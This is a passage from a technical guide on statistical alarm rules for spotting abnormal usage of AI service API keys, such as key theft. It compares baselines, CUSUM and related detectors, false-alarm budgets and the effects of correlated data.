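The constants α and γ lie between 0 and 1 and determine how quickly the model adapts. If α is 0.1 and the key jumps from 1,000 to 1,600 requests an hour, the level rises by 60 after the first hour and by more than 300, over half of the jump, after seven. The Holt-Winters method adds a trend to this model.

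**ARIMA** models predict each value from earlier values and earlier errors. If Z_t is the count after subtracting the daily and weekly pattern, the model is:

Z_t = c + φ₁Z_{t−1} + … + φ_pZ_{t−p} + e_t + θ₁e_{t−1} + … + θ_qe_{t−q}

For a series with a unit root, the same equation describes hourly changes instead of levels. With a single φ of 0.6, the standard deviation of the errors falls from 158 to 126, so an hour with 1,600 requests has a residual of 4.8. If the next hour also has 1,600 requests, the model predicts 1,360, and the residual is only 1.9. An ARIMA baseline is therefore good at detecting the start of a lasting change but may miss its continuation.

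**Count regression** predicts the expected count μ_t from known causes:

log μ_t = β₀ + h(hour) + w(weekday) + δE_t

Here E_t stands for a known event, such as a product launch. The logarithm keeps predictions positive and turns the effects into multipliers. Suppose the key's reference level is 1,000 requests, afternoons multiply it by 1.4 and Saturdays multiply it by 0.5. The prediction for a Saturday afternoon is then 700 requests. Unlike the other models, a regression splits each prediction into the effects of separate causes, so a person investigating an alarm can check whether the baseline accounted for a holiday or a launch.

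### Why a Poisson model sets the limit too low

A count regression also needs a distribution around μ_t. Textbooks often start with the Poisson distribution, which applies when requests arrive independently at a constant rate. Its variance equals its mean, so its standard deviation is the square root of the mean. For a mean of 1,000, the standard deviation is about 32, and a limit three standard deviations above the mean is about 1,095.

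But the key's actual standard deviation is 158, so 1,095 is only 0.6 standard deviations above the mean. If the counts follow a bell curve, about 27% of normal hours exceed the limit. The operator would expect about one false alarm a month and get six or seven a day. Counts like these, which vary more than a Poisson distribution allows, are called overdispersed.

One possible cause is that requests arrive in batches. If the customer's software sends 25 requests at a time, and the batches arrive independently at an average of 40 an hour, the hourly number of batches has a standard deviation of √40, or 6.3. The standard deviation of the number of requests is 25 times that, or 158. Another possible cause is that the underlying rate changes from hour to hour, for example because the number of employees working changes.

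The negative binomial distribution describes the case of a changing rate. It is a Poisson distribution whose rate itself varies from hour to hour according to a gamma distribution. Its variance is:

μ + μ²/k

A smaller k means more dispersion, and a very large k gives the Poisson distribution. For the key, the variance is 158², or about 25,000, which gives a k of about 42. The underlying rate then varies by about 15% around its average. The limit three standard deviations above the mean moves to 1,474.

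The negative binomial also has a longer tail above the mean than below it. Normal hours exceed 1,474 about 0.4% of the time, or once every eleven days, compared with once a month under a bell curve. Keeping false alarms to once a month requires a limit of about 1,540.

Assuming the wrong cause of overdispersion can make the limits wrong when usage grows. If the customer keeps sending batches of 25 and its average rises to 4,000 requests, the standard deviation doubles to 316. A negative binomial model with a k of 42 predicts about 620, so its limits would be nearly twice as wide as necessary. An operator can find out which formula fits by grouping past hours by their expected count and plotting each group's variance against its mean.

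Overdispersion can also disappear at short intervals. Zhang and colleagues counted requests per millisecond and found overdispersion only for dense models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, because the other groups of models had too few requests. For the invented key with a k of 42, and a rate that stays constant within each hour, the variance is 25 times the mean for hourly counts, 1.4 times the mean for counts per minute and almost equal to the mean for counts per second. An operator who checked only the counts per second would wrongly conclude that a Poisson model is adequate for hourly counts.

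A Poisson model sometimes describes short periods reasonably well. Xiang and colleagues found that requests to two reasoning models arrived in a roughly Poisson pattern, partly because people pause between conversation turns. The rate still changed with the daily cycle, so the regression would need an hourly effect.

### Launches, prices and rate limits as inputs

On the marketplace that Zhang and colleagues studied, new models, prices and trends rapidly shifted demand. A provider knows the dates of its own launches and price changes in advance and can include them in the regression as variables. For a permanent change, the variable is 0 before the date and 1 afterwards. If its coefficient δ is 0.405, usage after the change is 50% higher in every hour. For a one-day promotion, the variable is 1 on that day only. A launch that attracts many curious users may need both a permanent variable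 and a temporary one that fades over several days.

The size of the effect is unknown until the event happens, but earlier launches can provide a range. If they raised usage by between 20% and 80%, the operator can expect between 1,200 and 1,800 requests in an hour that used to bring 1,000, and has to widen the limits to cover that range. After a week of data, the new average has a standard error of about 12 requests if hours are independent, or 24 if neighbouring hours have a correlation of 0.6, so the operator can narrow the limits again.

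A regression cannot separate the effects of two events that happen at the same time. If a provider launches a model and cuts prices on the same day, only the combined effect is measurable. Likewise, if a thief starts using a customer's key on launch day, the launch coefficient includes the stolen traffic, and so does the baseline from then on. The operator can check for this by comparing the key's usage with that of other customers who use the new model.

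Rate limits cap the recorded count. Suppose the provider introduces a limit of 1,200 requests an hour and logs only the requests it accepts. If the customer tries to send more than 1,200 in about 10% of hours, each of those hours is logged as exactly 1,200. An alarm set at 1,474 can no longer go off, even if a thief tries to send 10,000 requests an hour. The operator should therefore also record rejected requests, or at least monitor how often the key reaches its limit.

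### Pretrained forecasting models

The models described so far must be fitted separately to each series, which is impractical for a company with millions of them. A pretrained forecasting model learns from a large collection of other series and then predicts a new one from its recent values, without further training. Researchers call this zero-shot forecasting.

Datadog, which sells monitoring software, has released Toto, a forecasting model for operational metrics. *This Time is Different* (Cohen, Khwaja and colleagues, 2025) describes the model, which has 151 million parameters and was trained on about 2.36 trillion data points. Datadog's monitoring of its own systems supplied 43% of the training mix. The paper also introduces BOOM, a benchmark of 2,807 operational series with 350 million observations. BOOM scores both the central prediction and the whole predicted distribution, each relative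 to a seasonal naive forecast, which repeats the last seasonal cycle. A score below 1 means the model did better than the naive forecast.

| Method | Error of the central prediction | Error of the predicted distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Toto | 0.617 | 0.375 |
| Moirai, another pretrained model | 0.710 | 0.428 |
| ARIMA, with automatic settings | 0.824 | 0.736 |
| Exponential smoothing, with automatic settings | 0.842 | 1.975 |
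| Seasonal naive | 1 | 1 |

The predicted distribution is more important for alarms than the central prediction because it determines the alarm limits. Exponential smoothing had a smaller central error than the naive forecast but nearly twice the distributional error, so limits based on it would often have been badly wrong.

Toner, Lee and colleagues at Huawei reached the opposite conclusion about pretrained models. In *Performance of Zero-Shot Time Series Foundation Models on Cloud Data* (2025), they tested six of them on 50 series of requests to Huawei's cloud functions, small programs that run on demand, from four data centres. A seasonal naive forecast, which repeats the last cycle, beat all six models in every data centre and at every forecast length. A simple linear model also beat most of them, although VisionTS did better than it in five of the twelve comparisons, mainly by copying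 the last cycle. In one data centre, VisionTS's forecasts had a median correlation of 0.9992 with the naive ones.

The two results are compatible. Toner and colleagues chose busy series and excluded highly random ones, which favours a method that repeats the previous day's values. BOOM's series are less periodic. The Huawei test also gave each model only 43 hours of history, less than two daily cycles, and included small versions of two models. It did not include Toto, which had an advantage on BOOM because it was trained on similar data. Busy API keys with a strong daily rhythm probably resemble the Huawei series, while keys with irregular usage may be closer to BOOM.

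BOOM is also an imperfect guide to AI usage logs. Its data come from Datadog's staging environment, where engineers test software before release, so the series may contain less human activity than those from a public service. *TelecomTS* (2025) criticises the benchmark for anonymising its series, which makes it impossible to tell what each one measures. BOOM tests forecasts of 48 to 900 steps, whereas an hourly alarm usually needs to forecast only the next hour.

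Newer models are more accurate. The largest of the five models released with *Toto 2.0* (Khwaja, Lettieri and colleagues, 2026) has 2.5 billion parameters. Its average rank on BOOM was 3.88, compared with 6.94 for the original Toto and 7.39 for Chronos-2, a competing model. But the new models predict only nine points of the distribution, from the 10th to the 90th percentile. For the invented key, the highest of these would be about 1,200 requests, which 10% of normal hours exceed. To set a limit that normal usage exceeds once in a thousand hours, the operator has to assume a shape for the rest of the tail. Khwaja and colleagues acknowledge that classical methods still behave more predictably on data unlike anything in training, and they list tails and regime shifts among the remaining weaknesses.

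A more accurate forecaster is not necessarily a better detector. Pretrained models have learned from so many patterns that they can predict anomalies too, which makes the residuals small when they should be large. For example, a model that has seen thousands of series jump and stay high may predict 1,600 requests as soon as the key has reached that level. In *Normality Constraint Learning* (2026), Zhou, Wang and colleagues tested eight pretrained models on ten anomaly detection datasets. The models' average scores were between 0.18 and 0.28, where 1 is perfect.

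To improve this, Zhou and colleagues used five samples of normal data to find the main directions in which the model's internal representations of normal behaviour vary. They then trained a small module that pulls new inputs towards those directions, so the model predicts anomalies less well. Average scores rose to between 0.28 and 0.34, a clear improvement, but detection is still far from reliable, and the method needs data that someone has already judged to be normal. The datasets included server metrics and spacecraft telemetry but no logs from AI services.

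Simple models remain worth testing. *Strong Linear Baselines Strike Back* (2026) shows a periodic series in which ordinary linear regression produced one clear peak at the anomaly, while more complex Transformer-based detectors produced several scattered peaks. The series was chosen as an illustration, so it is weak evidence of how often this happens. An operator can compare a pretrained model with the seasonal naive forecast on a service's own logs, and keep the pretrained model only if it detects more anomalies.

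### A key with no history

A new API key has no history of normal usage, so its first baseline has to come from other keys. Suppose similar new customers average 400 requests an hour, with a standard deviation of 300 between customers' averages and 158 between one customer's hourly counts. Before the key's first request, the operator predicts 400 requests an hour with a standard deviation of 339, the square root of 300² + 158². An initial limit three standard deviations above the prediction is about 1,420 requests an hour.

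The operator then gives increasing weight to the key's own data. After n independent hours, the weight is:

w = n / (n + 158²/300²)

If the first hour brings 1,000 requests, w is 0.78, and the new estimate is 0.78 × 1,000 + 0.22 × 400, or about 870. In practice, the operator should adjust the estimate more slowly, because neighbouring hours are correlated and the daily cycle can't be seen in a single hour. The operator can take the shape of that cycle from the other keys until the new key has a few weeks of its own data.

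A baseline averaged over a group of customers only works if the group is reasonably uniform. When a few customers send most of the requests, the overall average represents hardly any of them. Grouping customers by model and subscription plan helps, as does using logarithms, which keeps one very large customer from dominating the average. Ratios may stabilize sooner than counts, since the large clients at Alibaba varied mainly in their request rates.

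Pretrained models are another option. *CLOUDADV* (2026), a paper on choosing the size of rented cloud machines, tested Chronos-2 without further training because a customer's own data may be scarce or unavailable. Such a model still needs some recent values to forecast from, so it is less useful in the first hour of logging than on the second day.

### When the normal period contains misuse

A normal period may contain misuse that nobody noticed. Suppose a thief added 2,000 requests to each of 134 hours in the eight-week period, about 10% of the hours. The key's hourly average rises from 1,000 to 1,200 requests, and its standard deviation from 158 to about 620. A limit set three standard deviations above the average is then about 3,060. The stolen traffic has raised the limit so much that a typical hour containing it, with 3,000 requests, is not flagged.

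Medians are much less sensitive to a few extreme values. In the same example, the median is 1,022 instead of 1,000. To measure the spread, the operator can take the median distance from that median and multiply it by 1.48, which gives the standard deviation if the data follow a bell curve. The result is about 181, and the limit becomes 1,565, which the thief's hours now easily exceed.

Alternatively, the operator can trim the data by discarding, say, the highest and lowest 5% of values before computing the average and standard deviation. But this also removes extreme values that are part of normal usage. On clean data from the invented key, trimming lowers the standard deviation from 158 to about 125, and the limit falls to about 1,374. Normal hours would then exceed the limit seven times as often as intended, unless the operator corrects the standard deviation for the trimming.

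A median fails when misuse affects at least half of the values it is calculated from, which can happen even if misuse is rare overall. Suppose the operator calculates a separate median for each hour of the week, and the thief uses the key every Sunday from 3 to 4 a.m. The stolen traffic affects less than 1% of all hours but all eight values for that hour, so that hour's median is wrong. Smoothing the pattern across neighbouring hours, or comparing it with the pattern of similar customers, can reveal such an isolated peak.

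No statistical method can identify misuse that stayed constant throughout the baseline period, because the data contain no clean hours for comparison. The operator has to review the period using other information, for instance by asking the customer whether its bill matches the usage it expected. The operator also has to review the hours that a robust method leaves out. Some may be monthly batch jobs, which belong in the baseline as a known event, and others may be the first evidence of a theft. Deliberate attempts to distort the baseline require additional defences.

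## Choosing an alarm rule and its threshold

A baseline turns each hour's count into a residual, and an alarm rule determines which residuals to investigate. The calculations in this section assume that normal residuals are independent and follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A residual of 1 on the invented key then means 1,158 requests in an hour.

### Four rules for residuals

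The engineer Walter Shewhart developed the **fixed limit** for factory measurements in the 1920s. If r_t is the residual in hour t, the alarm sounds when

|r_t| > L

With L = 3, an hour on the key raises an alarm above 1,474 requests or below 526. The rule uses only the latest hour, so the key could receive 1,400 requests every hour for a week without an alarm, because each residual would be 2.5. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021) calls ignoring earlier data a loss of information. It also cites a proof that, for a given rate of false alarms, the fixed limit has the best chance of detecting a change in the hour it begins.

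An **exponentially weighted moving average** combines the latest residual with earlier ones:

z_t = λr_t + (1 − λ)z_{t−1}

If λ is 0.2, the latest hour has a weight of 20%, the hour before it 16%, and the one before that 12.8%. After the first few hours, the standard deviation of z_t settles at √(λ/(2 − λ)), or one third, so an alarm limit 2.938 standard deviations from zero is 0.98. If z_t starts at zero, a single hour needs a residual of at least 4.9 to reach that limit, but a lasting rise of one standard deviation in the residuals moves z_t towards 1.

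**CUSUM**, short for cumulative sum, adds up small departures until the total crosses a threshold. The statistician E. S. Page introduced it in 1954. For increases, the rule is:

C_t = max(0, C_{t−1} + r_t − k), with an alarm when C_t > h

The allowance k is usually half the size of the change the operator wants to detect, so a k of 0.5 suits a rise of one standard deviation. On average, the sum then loses 0.5 an hour during normal usage, so it keeps returning to zero, and gains 0.5 an hour after such a rise. A second sum, with the sign of r_t reversed, detects falls.

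Suppose the key's average has risen from 1,000 to about 1,158 requests an hour, and both rules start from zero.

| Hour | Requests | Residual | CUSUM (k = 0.5) | Weighted average (λ = 0.2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,190 | 1.20 | 0.70 | 0.24 |
| 2 | 1,060 | 0.38 | 0.58 | 0.27 |
| 3 | 1,330 | 2.09 | 2.17 | 0.63 |
| 4 | 980 | −0.13 | 1.54 | 0.48 |
| 5 | 1,260 | 1.65 | 2.69 | 0.71 |
| 6 | 1,210 | 1.33 | 3.52 | 0.84 |
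| 7 | 1,090 | 0.57 | 3.59 | 0.78 |
| 8 | 1,250 | 1.58 | 4.67 | 0.94 |
| 9 | 1,030 | 0.19 | 4.36 | 0.79 |
| 10 | 1,200 | 1.27 | 5.13 | 0.89 |

No hour comes close to 1,474 requests, so the fixed limit raises no alarm. CUSUM crosses a threshold of 5 in the tenth hour. The weighted average comes close to 0.98 in the eighth hour and then falls back.

CUSUM also helps investigators estimate the new average and when the change began. *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, a textbook chapter on quality control, estimates the new average from the sum and the number of hours since the sum was last zero. Here the estimate is 1,000 + 0.5 × 158 + 158 × 5.13/10, or about 1,160 requests an hour. The time of the last zero suggests when the change began, so investigators can decide which logs to read first.

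The operator often doesn't know how large a change to expect. The **generalised likelihood ratio** (GLR) tries every possible starting hour and, for each one, the size of change that fits the data best. For a change in the mean of bell-shaped residuals, this gives:

G_n = max over s of (r_s + … + r_n)² / (2(n − s + 1))

One hour with a residual of 3.8 scores 3.8²/2, or about 7.2. Nine consecutive hours with an average residual of 1.27 also score about 7.2. The rule can therefore detect both a short burst and a modest, lasting rise with one threshold, but the threshold has to account for the many combinations the rule tests.

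Xie and colleagues name computation as a major drawback, because an operator generally cannot update the GLR score from the previous hour's score alone. A common solution is to consider only starting points within a recent window. A one-week window with 10,000 keys requires 1.68 million sums an hour, which is little work for a modern computer. But the window also limits how much evidence of a very small rise can accumulate.

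### Average run length and detection delay

Two basic measures describe how well an alarm rule performs. The average run length is the expected time to the first false alarm when nothing has changed. The detection delay is the time from a real change to the alarm, and here it includes the hour in which the alarm sounds.

With a fixed limit of ±3 standard deviations, normally distributed residuals fall outside the limit about 0.27% of the time, so the average run length is 1/0.0027, or about 370 hours. If their mean rises by one standard deviation, about 2.3% of hours exceed the limit, so the average delay is about 44 hours.

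These are averages, and the actual times vary widely. With an average run length of 370 hours, there is a 36% chance of at least one false alarm in a given week.

CUSUM requires more work because its next value depends on the current one. *A Note on Efficient Performance Evaluation of the Cumulative Sum Chart* (Polunchenko, 2016) describes the standard approach, which goes back to Page. The expected time until an alarm from a given value of the sum equals one hour plus the average expected remaining time over the values it could take next. This gives an integral equation that can rarely be solved exactly, so statisticians approximate it with a system of linear equations and solve that by computer.

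The textbook chapter gives the results in observations, and each observation here is one hour. CUSUM has an allowance of 0.5 and a threshold of 5, and the weighted average has the settings described earlier.

| Lasting change, in standard deviations | Same change on the key | Fixed limit | CUSUM | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (average run length) | None | 370.4 | 465.4 | 465.5 |
| 0.5 | 79 requests an hour | 155.2 | 38.0 | 40.4 |
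| 1 | 158 | 43.9 | 10.4 | 10.4 |
| 2 | 316 | 6.3 | 4.0 | 3.7 |
| 3 | 474 | 2.0 | 2.6 | 2.4 |

CUSUM detects a rise of one standard deviation about four times as fast as the fixed limit and also has fewer false alarms. For a rise of three standard deviations, the fixed limit is slightly faster. A separate table from the software maker JMP shows the same pattern. At 2.5 standard deviations, CUSUM takes 3.11 observations and the fixed limit takes 3.24, and the fixed limit becomes faster a little above that point. Operators can run both rules together, but the false alarms from both then count towards the total.

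A weighted average with λ = 0.4 is a compromise. It detects a rise of three standard deviations in 1.95 hours, about as fast as the fixed limit, and a rise of one standard deviation in 12.7 hours. Its average run length is 370 hours.

The CUSUM delays are for a sum that is at zero when the change begins. According to Xie and colleagues, this is the worst case, because a sum already at 2, for example, is closer to the threshold. CUSUM's average delay therefore has a guaranteed maximum for a change of known size, whenever the change comes.

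The theory often treats the first alarm as the end of the process, but a monitoring system keeps running. Polunchenko and Tartakovsky (2011), in *State-of-the-Art in Sequential Change-Point Detection*, distinguish a single run from repeated use, in which the simplest policy is to restart the sum from zero after every alarm. If the operator suspects that the problem persists, it is better to give the sum a head start. Starting it at 2.5 instead of 0 reduces the average delay in detecting a rise of one standard deviation from 10.4 to 6.35 hours, while the average run length before a false alarm falls only from 465 to 430 hours. A head start would suit the first hours after a customer has replaced a stolen key, when the thief may have the new one too.

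### The shortest possible delay

No rule can have both a very long run length and a very short delay. The limit depends on how much evidence each hour provides. Let f₀ be the probability distribution of the counts before the change and f₁ the distribution after it. The Kullback-Leibler divergence from f₀ to f₁ is

D(f₁‖f₀) = ∫ f₁(x) log(f₁(x)/f₀(x)) dx

The logarithm compares how probable a count is under the two distributions. For a rise of one standard deviation on the key, it equals r − 0.5. A count of 1,158 requests in an hour is therefore e^0.5, or 1.65, times as probable after the rise as before it, while a count of 1,000 is 0.61 times as probable. The divergence is the average of this logarithm after the change, which here is 0.5 an hour. For a rise of δ standard deviations it is δ²/2, so a rise half as large provides a quarter of the evidence per hour.

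The classical result is that, as false alarms become rarer, the shortest achievable average delay approaches

log(average run length) / D(f₁‖f₀)

For a rise of one standard deviation and k = 0.5, CUSUM adds up exactly these logarithms. During normal usage, each time the sum rises above zero, it has a probability of at most e^−h of reaching the threshold h before returning to zero. *Sequential change-point detection* (2022) derives from this that reaching h takes at least e^h such excursions on average, so the average run length exceeds e^h. After the change, the sum grows by D an hour on average, so it reaches h in roughly h/D hours. Setting h to the logarithm of the required run length gives the formula's delay of about log(average run length)/D. Gary Lorden showed that no rule can do substantially better when run lengths are long, and George Moustakides later proved that CUSUM is exactly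 optimal for Lorden's worst-case definition of delay. Tze Leung Lai then proved Lorden's lower bound for a less pessimistic definition.

With an average run length of 465 hours, the formula gives a delay of 6.14/0.5, or 12.3 hours, but CUSUM's actual delay is 10.4 hours. The formula is accurate only for very long run lengths. With a threshold of h = 5, e^h is 148, much less than the actual run length, so log(465) overstates the threshold the operator needs.

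Delay grows with the logarithm of the run length, so making false alarms rarer adds relatively little delay. A tenfold longer run length adds log(10)/0.5, or 4.6 hours, to the delay for a rise of one standard deviation. For a rise of a tenth of a standard deviation, or 16 requests an hour, the divergence is only 0.005, and the same tenfold increase adds 460 hours. *Quickest Change Detection* (Veeravalli and Banerjee, 2012) shows a simulated change of this size that took about 500 observations to detect, which would be three weeks of hourly counts on the key.

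The divergence also applies to changes that don't affect the mean. If the key still averages 1,000 requests but its standard deviation rises from 158 to 300, the divergence is 0.66, so each hour provides more evidence than it would after a rise of one standard deviation in the mean. The CUSUM above adds up the likelihood ratio for a change in the mean, so to use this evidence the operator has to add up the likelihood ratio for a change in variance.

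This result assumes that observations are independent and that both distributions are known. Xie and colleagues describe versions for dependent data, in which the operator has to model each observation given the earlier ones. If the operator ignores positive correlation between hours, false alarms can be far more frequent than the tables indicate. The operator also rarely knows the distribution after the change, because it is hard to predict how many requests a thief will send.

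### A false-alarm budget for 10,000 keys

One false alarm every 370 hours seems acceptable for a single key, but an operator with 10,000 keys would get about 27 an hour, or nearly 650 a day. CUSUM with a threshold of 5 still produces about 21 an hour. If keys tend to be busy at the same time, these averages hold, but the false alarms come in clusters.

Suppose the operator can investigate one false alarm a day. Each key then needs an average run length of 240,000 hours. Published tables seldom extend that far, but an approximation by David Siegmund does. Sandeep and Mukhopadhyay (2024), in *A Multi-objective Economic Statistical Design of CUSUM Chart*, use it because it is simple. For an allowance of 0.5, sums in both directions and a rise of one standard deviation, it becomes:

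average run length ≈ e^m − m − 1

detection delay ≈ 2(e^−m + m − 1)

Here m is h + 1.166. A threshold of 5 gives a run length of 469 hours and a delay of 10.3 hours, close to the tabulated 465 and 10.4. A run length of 240,000 hours requires an m of about 12.4, which means a threshold of about 11.2 and a delay of about 22.8 hours. Raising the threshold from 5 to 11.2 therefore cuts the false-alarm rate per key by a factor of more than 500 and slightly more than doubles the delay. If the operator monitors only increases, a threshold of about 10.5 is enough, with a delay of 21.4 hours.

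The fixed limit does much worse under the same budget. It has to increase from 3 to 4.6 standard deviations, or 1,727 requests an hour, so it no longer raises an alarm for the hour with 1,600 requests. It would take an average of about 6,400 hours, or nearly nine months, to detect a lasting rise of one standard deviation. For a rise of three standard deviations, it takes about 18 hours and CUSUM takes about 5. The fixed limit is faster than CUSUM only for changes larger than about four standard deviations.

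| Rule for 10,000 keys | False alarms | Delay for a rise of one standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed limit of 3 | 27 an hour | 44 hours |
| CUSUM with threshold 5 | 21 an hour | 10 hours |
| Fixed limit of 4.6 | 1 a day | About 6,400 hours |
| CUSUM with threshold 11.2 | 1 a day | 23 hours |

A budget of one false alarm a day is arbitrary, and an operator could derive a better one from costs. Sandeep and Mukhopadhyay choose the settings of a CUSUM to minimise both the delay and the cost per cycle, which includes searches after false alarms. Suppose each investigation costs $50, ten keys a month undergo a real rise of one standard deviation, and each hour of delay in detecting a rise costs $20. Raising the threshold from 11.2 to 12.2 then cuts the monthly cost of false alarms by about $950 and raises the cost of delays by $400. The total cost is lowest at a threshold of about 12.5. The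 main weakness of this method is that the operator usually has to guess the rate of real changes.

The operator can also set one budget for all keys together. Lu, Chen and Li (2022), in *Optimal Parallel Sequential Change Detection under Generalized Performance Measures*, argue that running a separate rule on each series is often a poor choice when the goal concerns the whole collection. From an estimate of how often changes occur and the data, their method calculates the probability that each series has already changed. It then uses all the probabilities together to choose which series to flag.

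With so many keys, an operator who wants a low probability of missing any changed series may have to flag nearly all of them. For example, if each of 10,000 keys independently had a 0.1% chance of having changed, at least one almost certainly would have. Lu and colleagues therefore suggest allowing a certain number of misses in large collections. Their model also removes a series permanently once it has been flagged. That suits a leaked exam question, one of their examples, but not a key flagged by a false alarm, because the customer will keep using it.

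### Thresholds for rare spikes

The limit of 1,727 requests depends on the far tail of the normal distribution, where the model is least reliable. If the key's counts instead follow a negative binomial distribution with k = 42, which has a longer tail, about 0.006% of normal hours exceed the limit. Across 10,000 keys, that is about 14 false alarms a day instead of one. CUSUM is less sensitive to the shape of the tail because it combines many hours, but a single legitimate spike can still trigger it. For example, a batch job with 5,000 requests has a residual of 25, which alone pushes the sum past the threshold of 11.2. To prevent this, the operator can cap each residual at, say, 4 before adding it and use a separate rule for spikes.

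Extreme value theory provides thresholds for that separate rule. Siffer, Fouque and colleagues (2017), in *Anomaly Detection in Streams with Extreme Value Theory*, developed a method for data streams because most existing approaches relied on manual thresholds or on assumptions about the distribution. It uses a technique called peaks over threshold:

1. Choose an initial threshold u that a small share of past values exceed.
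2. Subtract u from each of those values to get the excesses.
3. Fit a generalised Pareto distribution to the excesses. It has a scale β and a shape ξ, and a larger ξ means a heavier tail.
4. Choose the probability q with which a normal value may exceed the final limit, and calculate that limit.

If N of n past values exceed u, the limit is:

z_q = u + (β/ξ)((qn/N)^−ξ − 1)

When ξ is 0, this becomes u + β log(N/(qn)).

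Suppose 88 of the 8,760 hours in a year, or about 1%, exceeded 1,400 requests, and the fitted scale is 60. The operator wants a limit that normal usage exceeds once in 10,000 hours. The limit is about 1,680 requests with a shape of 0 and about 2,000 with a shape of 0.3. With a bell curve, the limit would have been 1,588.

*Spliced Binned-Pareto Distribution for robust modeling of heavy-tailed time series* (2021) explains that a high initial threshold u leaves few excesses and makes the estimates noisy, while a low one includes ordinary values and biases the fit. With the 88 excesses in the example, the standard error of ξ is more than 0.1. Errors in ξ affect the required limit more as it moves further beyond the data. For one false alarm in 240,000 hours, the limit is about 1,870 requests if ξ is 0 and 3,270 if it is 0.3.

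No operator can check such a limit against the history of one key, because 240,000 hours is about 27 years. Pooling the residuals of many similar keys provides a larger number of extreme values, provided their tails are alike. The method also requires the tail to stay the same over time, although Siffer and colleagues developed a variant for series that drift.

### Two rules from product documentation

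Grafana's usage alert compares a moving average with limits from a week earlier. It allows 2 standard deviations for a 6-hour average (high sensitivity), 2.5 for 12 hours (medium) and 3.5 for 24 hours (low). It monitors the volume of metrics, logs or traces that customers send to Grafana, but an AI provider could use the same design for tokens. By default it also detects drops, because telemetry can stop arriving without generating an error.

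The documentation doesn't specify how Grafana calculates the standard deviation, which has a large effect on the false-alarm rate. If the 12-hour averages are normally distributed around a perfectly known baseline, 1.2% of them fall outside 2.5 standard deviations. If the baseline is instead last week's average, which is equally noisy, and the limits ignore that noise, 7.7% do. Consecutive 12-hour averages also share most of their data, so one unusual stretch can keep the value outside the limits for several hours. An operator should therefore count the alarms on past data instead of inferring the false-alarm rate from the number of standard deviations.

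The security software company Elastic published a rule for Amazon Bedrock, a service that provides models from several developers. Elastic's *Potential Abuse of Resources by High Token Count and Large Response Sizes* uses no baseline. Every ten minutes, the rule searches the last hour of logs for users who meet three conditions:

- their longest prompt had more than 5,000 tokens
- they made more than 10 requests
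- their answers averaged more than 500 tokens

The rule then calculates a score by multiplying the length of the longest prompt in thousands of tokens, the number of requests, and the average answer length divided by 500. It keeps users with a score above 10. But anyone who meets the three conditions makes at least 11 requests and scores more than 55, so this threshold removes nobody, and the score only affects the order in which users appear.

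Fixed thresholds like these treat all customers alike. A lawyer who sends one 6,000-token contract among 11 requests and gets answers averaging 600 tokens meets all three conditions. The invented key never meets all three, even if a thief increases its usage from 1,000 to 10,000 requests an hour, because its answers average 180 tokens. Elastic's investigation guide recommends checking whether the user has a business reason for heavy usage and whether the activity took place at a normal time of day, but the query checks neither. Elastic no longer updates this page, so later versions of the rule may differ. Fixed thresholds have the advantage of working from a customer's first hour, because they need no history.

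## What happens when the assumptions fail, and the remedies

The run lengths and delays calculated so far hold when the residuals are independent and normally distributed, with a mean that stays at zero. Usage logs can violate all three conditions, and an alarm rule's actual run lengths and delays are then very different from those in its published tables.

### False alarms from correlated hours

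Fearnhead and Fryzlewicz (2022), in *Detecting A Single Change-point*, measured the effect of autocorrelation by simulating series with a constant mean in which each value was correlated with the one before. They tested each complete series for a single change in the mean, using a threshold that would have given false positives in 5% of series with independent values. False positives became more frequent as the correlation increased.

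This happens because averages of correlated values vary more. If ρ_h is the correlation between values h hours apart, the variance of a long average is larger than under independence by the factor

v = 1 + 2(ρ₁ + ρ₂ + …)

If the correlation between neighbouring hours is ρ and decays geometrically with lag, v equals (1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ). For the invented API key, with an autocorrelation of 0.5, v is 3. The standard deviation of a single hour is still 158 requests, but the long-run variance triples because a busy hour tends to be followed by another, so the excesses add up instead of cancelling.

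A fixed limit of three standard deviations uses only one hour at a time, so 0.27% of normal hours still fall outside it, although they now come in clusters. CUSUM adds up many hours and suffers much more. A diffusion approximation, which treats the sum as continuous random motion with the correct drift and long-run variance, extends the earlier formulas for an allowance of 0.5:

average run length ≈ v(e^m − m − 1)

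detection delay ≈ 2v(e^−m + m − 1)

Here m is (h + 1.166√v)/v. With a threshold of 5, the run length falls from about 469 hours to about 20. Raising the threshold to about 13 restores the run length but increases the delay in detecting a rise of one standard deviation from about 10 hours to about 25. All these figures are approximate, and the 20 hours is the roughest because the method works best for long run lengths.

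The problem is worse for an operator with many keys. A threshold of 11.2 was enough to limit 10,000 keys to one false alarm a day. With an autocorrelation of 0.5, the same approximation gives each key a run length of about 230 hours instead of 240,000, which means roughly a thousand false alarms a day across all 10,000.

Autocorrelation can also distort estimates of the standard deviation. Analysts often calculate these from the differences between neighbouring values, because a lasting change in the mean affects only one difference. But Fearnhead and Fryzlewicz point out that positive correlation shrinks these differences, which makes the estimate too low. For the key, the estimate would be 112 requests instead of 158, so an operator who wanted a limit three standard deviations above the mean would set it at 1,335. Normal usage would exceed that about once every two and a half days.

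Heavy tails cause a different pattern of errors. In a second simulation, Fearnhead and Fryzlewicz drew independent values from a heavy-tailed distribution and again got extra false positives, mostly near the beginning or end of a series. A change detected there has only a few values on one side, so one extreme value can dominate their average. Requiring at least 25 values on each side reduced the false positives.

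### Why the average run length can mislead

With independent data, the time to the first false alarm roughly follows an exponential distribution, so its average determines the risk in any week. Pergamenchtchikov and Tartakovsky (2015), in *Asymptotically optimal pointwise and minimax quickest change-point detection for dependent data*, explain that dependent data are not guaranteed to follow this pattern. A rule can have a long average time to the first false alarm and still have a high probability of one in a particular period.

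For example, suppose the customer uses one of two scheduling programs and the operator doesn't know which. The first false alarm comes after an average of 20 hours with one program and 918 hours with the other. If both programs are equally likely, the average run length is 469 hours. But the chance of a false alarm in the first week is about 58%, compared with 30% if the hours were independent and the average run length were the same.

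Pergamenchtchikov and Tartakovsky therefore limit the probability of a false alarm within a window of fixed length, wherever the window starts. If T is the time of the first alarm and the window has m hours, the conditional version of this criterion is

P(T < k + m | T ≥ k) ≤ β

for every starting hour k in the monitoring period, when nothing has changed. An operator might require a probability of at most 5% in any week, given no alarm before that week. With independent hours, this corresponds to an average run length of about 3,300 hours. The scheduling example would fail the requirement in its first week, whatever its average.

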